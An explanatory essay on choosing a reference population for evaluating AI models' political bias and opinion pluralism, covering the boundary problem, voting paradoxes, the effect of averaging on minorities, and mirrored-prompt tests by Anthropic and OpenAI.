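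Counting all of humanity avoids drawing that line. Baum quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who argued that an AI's programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else. An evaluator would have to combine national surveys, and the result depends on how the countries are weighted. If 30 percent agree with a statement in a country of 1.4 billion people and 80 percent agree in a country of 10 million, overall agreement is 55 percent when the countries count equally and 30 percent when every person counts equally. A survey of adults would also omit children, and Baum notes that about a quarter of humanity is under 15.

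People with relevant experience know things that others don't. A wheelchair user can explain which street closures would cut her off from a pharmacy. That is a good reason to ask her about the consequences, but it is less clear that she should have a larger say in how much inconvenience drivers ought to accept. Shopkeepers and delivery drivers have relevant experience too, so whoever chooses which experience is relevant can largely decide the result.

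The argument for counting the opinions of people who have deliberated is that they have heard the evidence and the other side, which can noticeably change their opinions. In Baum's terms, whether to use these opinions is mostly a choice about measurement, since the same residents could answer before or after deliberating. He doubts that reflection reliably improves people's views. He cites the philosopher David Benatar, who reasoned carefully and concluded that having children is wrong, a view that would end humanity if everyone acted on it.

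### Why can't people vote on who votes?

An evaluator who wanted to ask the public who should count would first have to decide whom to ask. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. Frederick Whelan, quoted in Tännsjö's *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy*, argues that democracy is a method by which a group makes decisions, so it cannot settle "the logically prior matter of the constitution of the group".

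In a hypothetical city with 1,000 residents and 800 commuters who drive in, 55 percent of the residents want only residents to decide on car-free streets, while 90 percent of the commuters want a say. If the residents vote on who gets to decide, they exclude the commuters by 55 percent to 45. If everyone votes, 1,170 of the 1,800 people, or 65 percent, want to include the commuters. Both votes are democratic, and in each one the voters choose their own group as the electorate.

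The choice of electorate also changes the standard for a model. If 60 percent of residents and 30 percent of commuters favour car-free streets, the standard is 60 percent support when only residents count and 47 percent when both groups do.

*Who Should Decide?* (Valentini, 2024) describes three main answers to the boundary problem. The first would give a say to everyone affected by a decision, the second to everyone subjected to it, and the third to people who share national, social or cultural ties.

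Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, develops the first answer, that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Counting only the people actually affected is circular, because who is affected depends on what the group decides, and what it decides depends on who belongs to it. Goodin would therefore include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which means virtually everyone in the world. Critics reply that the principle can then no longer be used to draw lines between electorates, as it was meant to be. Some also argue that democracy needs a bounded group whose members see one another as equals.

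Counting everyone subject to a decision gives a more definite group, because a law applies to particular people. But a chatbot's answers aren't binding on anyone, so this approach is little help to an evaluator.

Valentini doubts that any one principle fits every case. She argues that we value democratic methods for what they promote, such as equality, self-determination and peace, so the right group depends on which of these is at stake. This is the most useful answer for evaluators, because they can usually say what a test is for. A country's residents are a sensible reference for a model that will summarise a national debate, but not for one that will advise a hospital on what patients want.

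An evaluator can also report a model's distance from more than one population, such as a city's residents and its commuters. A mayoral election doesn't allow this, because two electorates can't each choose their own mayor of the same city. The boundary problem is harder to avoid when a developer has to train a single model towards one group's opinions.

In *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, Arrhenius mentions two related disputes, over how much knowledge and rationality a person needs to take part and over whether someone should represent future generations. Most opinion surveys settle both without discussion, by interviewing adults regardless of what they know and leaving out future generations.

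### One group can give several answers

Even if everyone agreed on the group, different ways of measuring its opinions could produce very different references. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses compared with present ones. The rates ranged from −6 percent, which makes the future more important than the present, to infinity, which makes the future worthless. Some of the variation came from what was at stake, such as money or health, but Baum attributes much of it to how researchers measured the rates. He also describes an environmentalist who drives fast. She would say on a questionnaire that she wants cars to save energy, but researchers who watched her drive would infer the opposite.

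Aggregation can fail even when everyone has a clear opinion. Suppose three residents rank three policies on car-free streets:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident 1 | Expand broadly | Expand with exemptions | Keep current access |
| Resident 2 | Expand with exemptions | Keep current access | Expand broadly |
| Resident 3 | Keep current access | Expand broadly | Expand with exemptions |

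Two of the group's three members prefer broad expansion to exemptions, two prefer exemptions to current access, and two prefer current access to broad expansion. Whichever policy an evaluator names as the group's opinion, a majority prefers another. This is Condorcet's paradox, and it is a good reason to compare a model with the distribution of opinions instead of a single public view.

A distribution still doesn't show how much people care. The bus driver may depend on her exemption, and a neighbour may oppose it after barely thinking about it, but each counts as one person. Baum considers giving strong preferences more weight, but an evaluator would then have to compare how strongly different people feel. Some people also hold values they refuse to trade off.

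GCRI's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* points out that all three choices give interested parties a chance to influence the result. If an evaluator announced that a forum would set the standard for a popular model, campaigners would have a reason to join it.

### Should common views count for more?

The main argument for distributional pluralism, which gives common views more weight, is fairness. A developer that departs from the public's proportions has to choose its own, and it has no special right to do so. Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* quotes Shibani Santurkar, who led the OpinionQA study, as saying that certain models often express the dominant view of some groups and underrepresent others. She thinks the models "should be more closely aligned".

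Matching a population's distribution of opinions is clearly right for some uses. Sorensen and colleagues mention simulating populations and testing surveys before real people take them. A model that gave rare opinions extra weight would be inaccurate at those tasks.

The case is weaker for a general-purpose chatbot, because many people can be wrong about the same fact. If 20 percent of a population believes a false claim about vaccines, a model that matches the population will assert it in a fifth of its answers on the subject. Averaging opinions can correct errors when people err in different directions. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a reply to researchers who used crowdsourced moral judgements, describes a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess was very close. But it argues that moral questions differ because no measurement can show whether the average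 judgement is right.

Another objection is that popular opinions can be prejudiced. *A Word on Machine Ethics* gives the example of anti-Roma views, which most people hold in some parts of Europe. A model trained on local judgements could adopt them. Sorensen and colleagues accept that distributional pluralism has this problem, because a model that matches a population will repeat common opinions more often, even when they are harmful.

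Much of this objection goes away if the model reports opinions instead of adopting them. An evaluator can check a factual statement like "About 60 percent of residents support the plan" against a good survey. A model that supports the plan in 60 percent of its conversations and opposes it in the rest also matches that figure, but each user sees only one side and doesn't learn how residents are split.

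### What averaging does to minorities

The Moral Machine is a website that asks people whom a self-driving car should hit when its brakes fail. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) reports that the site has collected more than 30 million responses from over 180 countries, but objects that the data measure what people prefer rather than what is ethical. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) used about 18 million of these choices, from 1.3 million people, to design a way for a car to make such decisions.

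The system describes each person by a vector, a list of numbers for how much they care about each feature of an outcome, such as the victims' ages. It then averages everyone's vectors, and the car picks the outcome that scores higher under the averaged vector.

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examine what this does to a minority. They assume two groups whose members all agree with one another. Let *α* be the minority's share of the population and *φ* the angle between the two groups' vectors, which is larger when the groups disagree more. The average vector then lies at an angle *ψ* from the majority's, where

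tan ψ = α sin φ ÷ (1 − α + α cos φ)

The minority gets its way in a share ψ ÷ φ of the cases on which the groups disagree. For a minority of 30 percent, this gives:

| Angle between the groups | Cases on which they disagree | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |

The minority always wins less than its 30 percent share, and it does worst when the groups are furthest apart. It can do even worse if people misreport their preferences, because the majority can exaggerate its position just enough to cancel the minority's influence. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute in any stable outcome, meaning one where neither group would gain by changing its report.

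One alternative is to take the median of each number in the vectors. This removes the incentive to lie, but the majority then wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Another is random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences. The minority then wins exactly 30 percent of the disputes and nobody has a reason to lie, but economists have criticised this method for leaving too much to chance.

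A model with distributional pluralism behaves much like a random dictatorship, because it gives each answer as often as people do. It is therefore fairer to minorities than averaging is. But if each response gives only one view, a view that 1 percent of people hold will be missing from 99 percent of responses.

Real groups are less uniform than the two in the proof, but Feffer and colleagues say the problem remains when members of a group disagree with each other. They conclude that a better voting rule can't reconcile conflicting values on its own, and recommend that people also debate those values.

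### Should every side get equal treatment?

One way to protect minorities is to ignore the size of each side. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes "maximum equal approval", under which the same percentage of people on each side should agree that an answer fairly includes their perspective, and that percentage should be as high as possible.

The rule can favour a different answer from the one most people like. Suppose 80 percent of the public is on one side of a question and 20 percent on the other:

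| | Approval on the larger side | Approval on the smaller side | Approval overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 90% | 30% | 78% |
| Answer B | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Answer A pleases more people, but Stray's rule favours B. That choice seems right for a chatbot that people on both sides use to learn about politics. Read strictly, though, the rule would also favour an answer with 65 percent approval on each side over one with 90 percent on one side and 70 percent on the other, even though both sides prefer the second. An evaluator could avoid this by maximising approval on the less satisfied side instead of requiring equality.

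With equal treatment, it also matters a great deal who counts as a side. Baum compares equal treatment to the US Senate, where every state has two seats whatever its population. This protects small states but gives each of their residents more representation than a resident of a large state. If every side had an equal claim on a chatbot's answer, a tiny movement would gain from being recognised as a separate side, and a large movement could gain by splitting in two. Sorensen and colleagues warn of false balance, in which a model makes a fringe view look as credible as a well-supported one. They suggest the model could state how much support each view has, which would again require prevalence data.

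Stray's rule also requires a reference population, because an evaluator has to find people from each side and ask whether they approve of an answer. Paid volunteers may judge it differently from others on their side.

### What makes a view reasonable?

An evaluator who wants to keep fringe views out of an Overton test needs a definition of a reasonable answer. Sorensen and colleagues accept an answer if suggestive evidence supports it or if "significant swaths of the population" agree with it. Designers can add restrictions, for example for safety.

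The second criterion requires a position to have enough support, but it does not specify how much or from which population. Suppose an evaluator sets the threshold at 10 percent, and that 6 percent of the country, 12 percent of the city and 45 percent of people with limited mobility support expanding car-free streets with exemptions. That position counts as reasonable in the city but not in the country. If the other two positions meet the threshold in both populations, a response that mentions only those two has a coverage of 1.0 against the national list and 0.67 against the city's.

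A view also needs to meet only one of the criteria, so anti-Roma prejudice qualifies under the second wherever enough people share it, however poor the evidence. Only the designers' extra restrictions could exclude it, and those depend on the designers' own judgement. A scientific hypothesis with few supporters can meet the first criterion, but someone has to assess the evidence.

The definition of a correct answer has a similar weakness. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it. Under the second criterion, the claim that the Sun goes round the Earth might have counted as correct for much of history.

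Sorensen and colleagues suggest polling people on which answers are reasonable. This is different from asking which answers they agree with, since people can reject an opinion and still consider it reasonable. A view that 5 percent of people hold and 60 percent consider reasonable would fail a 10 percent threshold for agreement but pass the same threshold for reasonableness.

Polling on reasonableness can also hurt minorities. If a view counts as reasonable only when a majority says it is, a religious group that makes up 12 percent of the public can have its beliefs excluded by everyone else. An evaluator could prevent this by polling several groups separately and accepting any view that enough people in one of them consider reasonable. But the evaluator would then have to choose the groups, which is another decision about whose opinions count.

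### Can mirrored requests avoid the problem?

Some tests of political bias don't use a reference population. They compare a model's responses to opposite requests, such as to write one essay supporting stricter gun laws and another opposing them. An evaluator can check whether the two essays are equally good without knowing how many people support stricter laws.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. A grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, decides whether one response is better or the two are similarly helpful. According to Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, a pair counts as even-handed if the grader gives "similarly helpful" a probability of at least about one half. Separate scores cover refusals and how often a response acknowledges the other side. The models in the original test are now several generations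 old:

| Model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Anthropic still reports on political even-handedness, for example in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. In October 2026, it reported an even-handedness score of 99 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) by The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site. The site also tested Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 on 36 prompt pairs of its own, and a judge from outside Anthropic rated the models even-handed on 34 to 36 of them. Even a perfect 36 is compatible with a true rate of about 90 percent, so the test is too small to confirm the 99 percent.

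OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A grader model scores each response separately, from 0 to 1, for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, expressing political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without a good reason. The GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower, or less biased, than OpenAI's earlier models.

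OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's responses showed signs of political bias. The estimate covers all responses, including those about recipes or computer code. If 1 percent of responses were about politics, up to 1 percent of those could show signs of bias under this estimate.

Both tests depend on judgements about people, including which disputes matter, even though neither requires a count of opinions. OpenAI took its topics from the platforms of the major American parties and from prominent cultural issues, and Anthropic chose subjects that often come up in American politics. Anthropic gave every pair equal weight, but says that an ideal test might weight topics by current public opinion or some other measure of their importance. An evaluator who used public opinion would need to decide whose opinions to include.

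Evaluators also have to judge which positions are opposites. A test that pairs a request for car-free streets with a request against them leaves out the bus driver who wants an exemption. Two sides may suit a country with two main parties, but many countries have more. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a study of how six models wrote about 107 Swedish political issues. Grok deviated significantly on migration, crime and gender, while the others usually stayed near the middle of Swedish politics. That middle depends on the positions of Sweden's parties, so the same texts could look one-sided in another country.

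The requests may also differ in more than their politics. In one of OpenAI's examples, the mildly liberal prompt is about people's motives, asking why conservatives oppose immigrants coming over the southern border, while the mildly conservative one is about a policy, asking about the costs of an open border. OpenAI found that strongly charged liberal prompts made its models less objective than strongly charged conservative ones did. The models may treat the two sides differently, or the liberal prompts may be more provocative. To find out, an evaluator could ask people from both sides to rate how charged the prompts are.

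Deciding whether two responses are equally helpful is also difficult. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed on 92 percent of pairs when both acted as graders, while human raters in a similar test agreed on 85 percent. The models' agreement is less impressive given that most pairs are even-handed. Two graders that each called 90 percent of the pairs even-handed at random would agree on 82 percent. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes accepted pairs in which one response only said that the issue was complex, while Claude marked such pairs as uneven. Even if two models agreed perfectly, liberals and conservatives might not agree with them.

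A model can also pass a mirrored test by treating both sides equally when it shouldn't, such as by giving equal help with requests to deny the Holocaust and to describe it. OpenAI penalises one-sided coverage only where there are "multiple, legitimate viewpoints", so its grader needs a standard for which viewpoints are legitimate, much as an Overton test needs one for which are reasonable.

Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025) argues that true political neutrality is impossible and that developers can only approximate it. Stanford Graduate School of Business quotes Andrew Hall, one of the researchers behind Model Slant, who suggests that companies could measure whether users perceive answers as slanted and adjust their models accordingly. This would make users the reference population. If two thirds of them are liberal, an answer that seems fair to the average user may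 still seem slanted to most conservatives, so the company would have to decide whether to count users equally or give each side an equal say.
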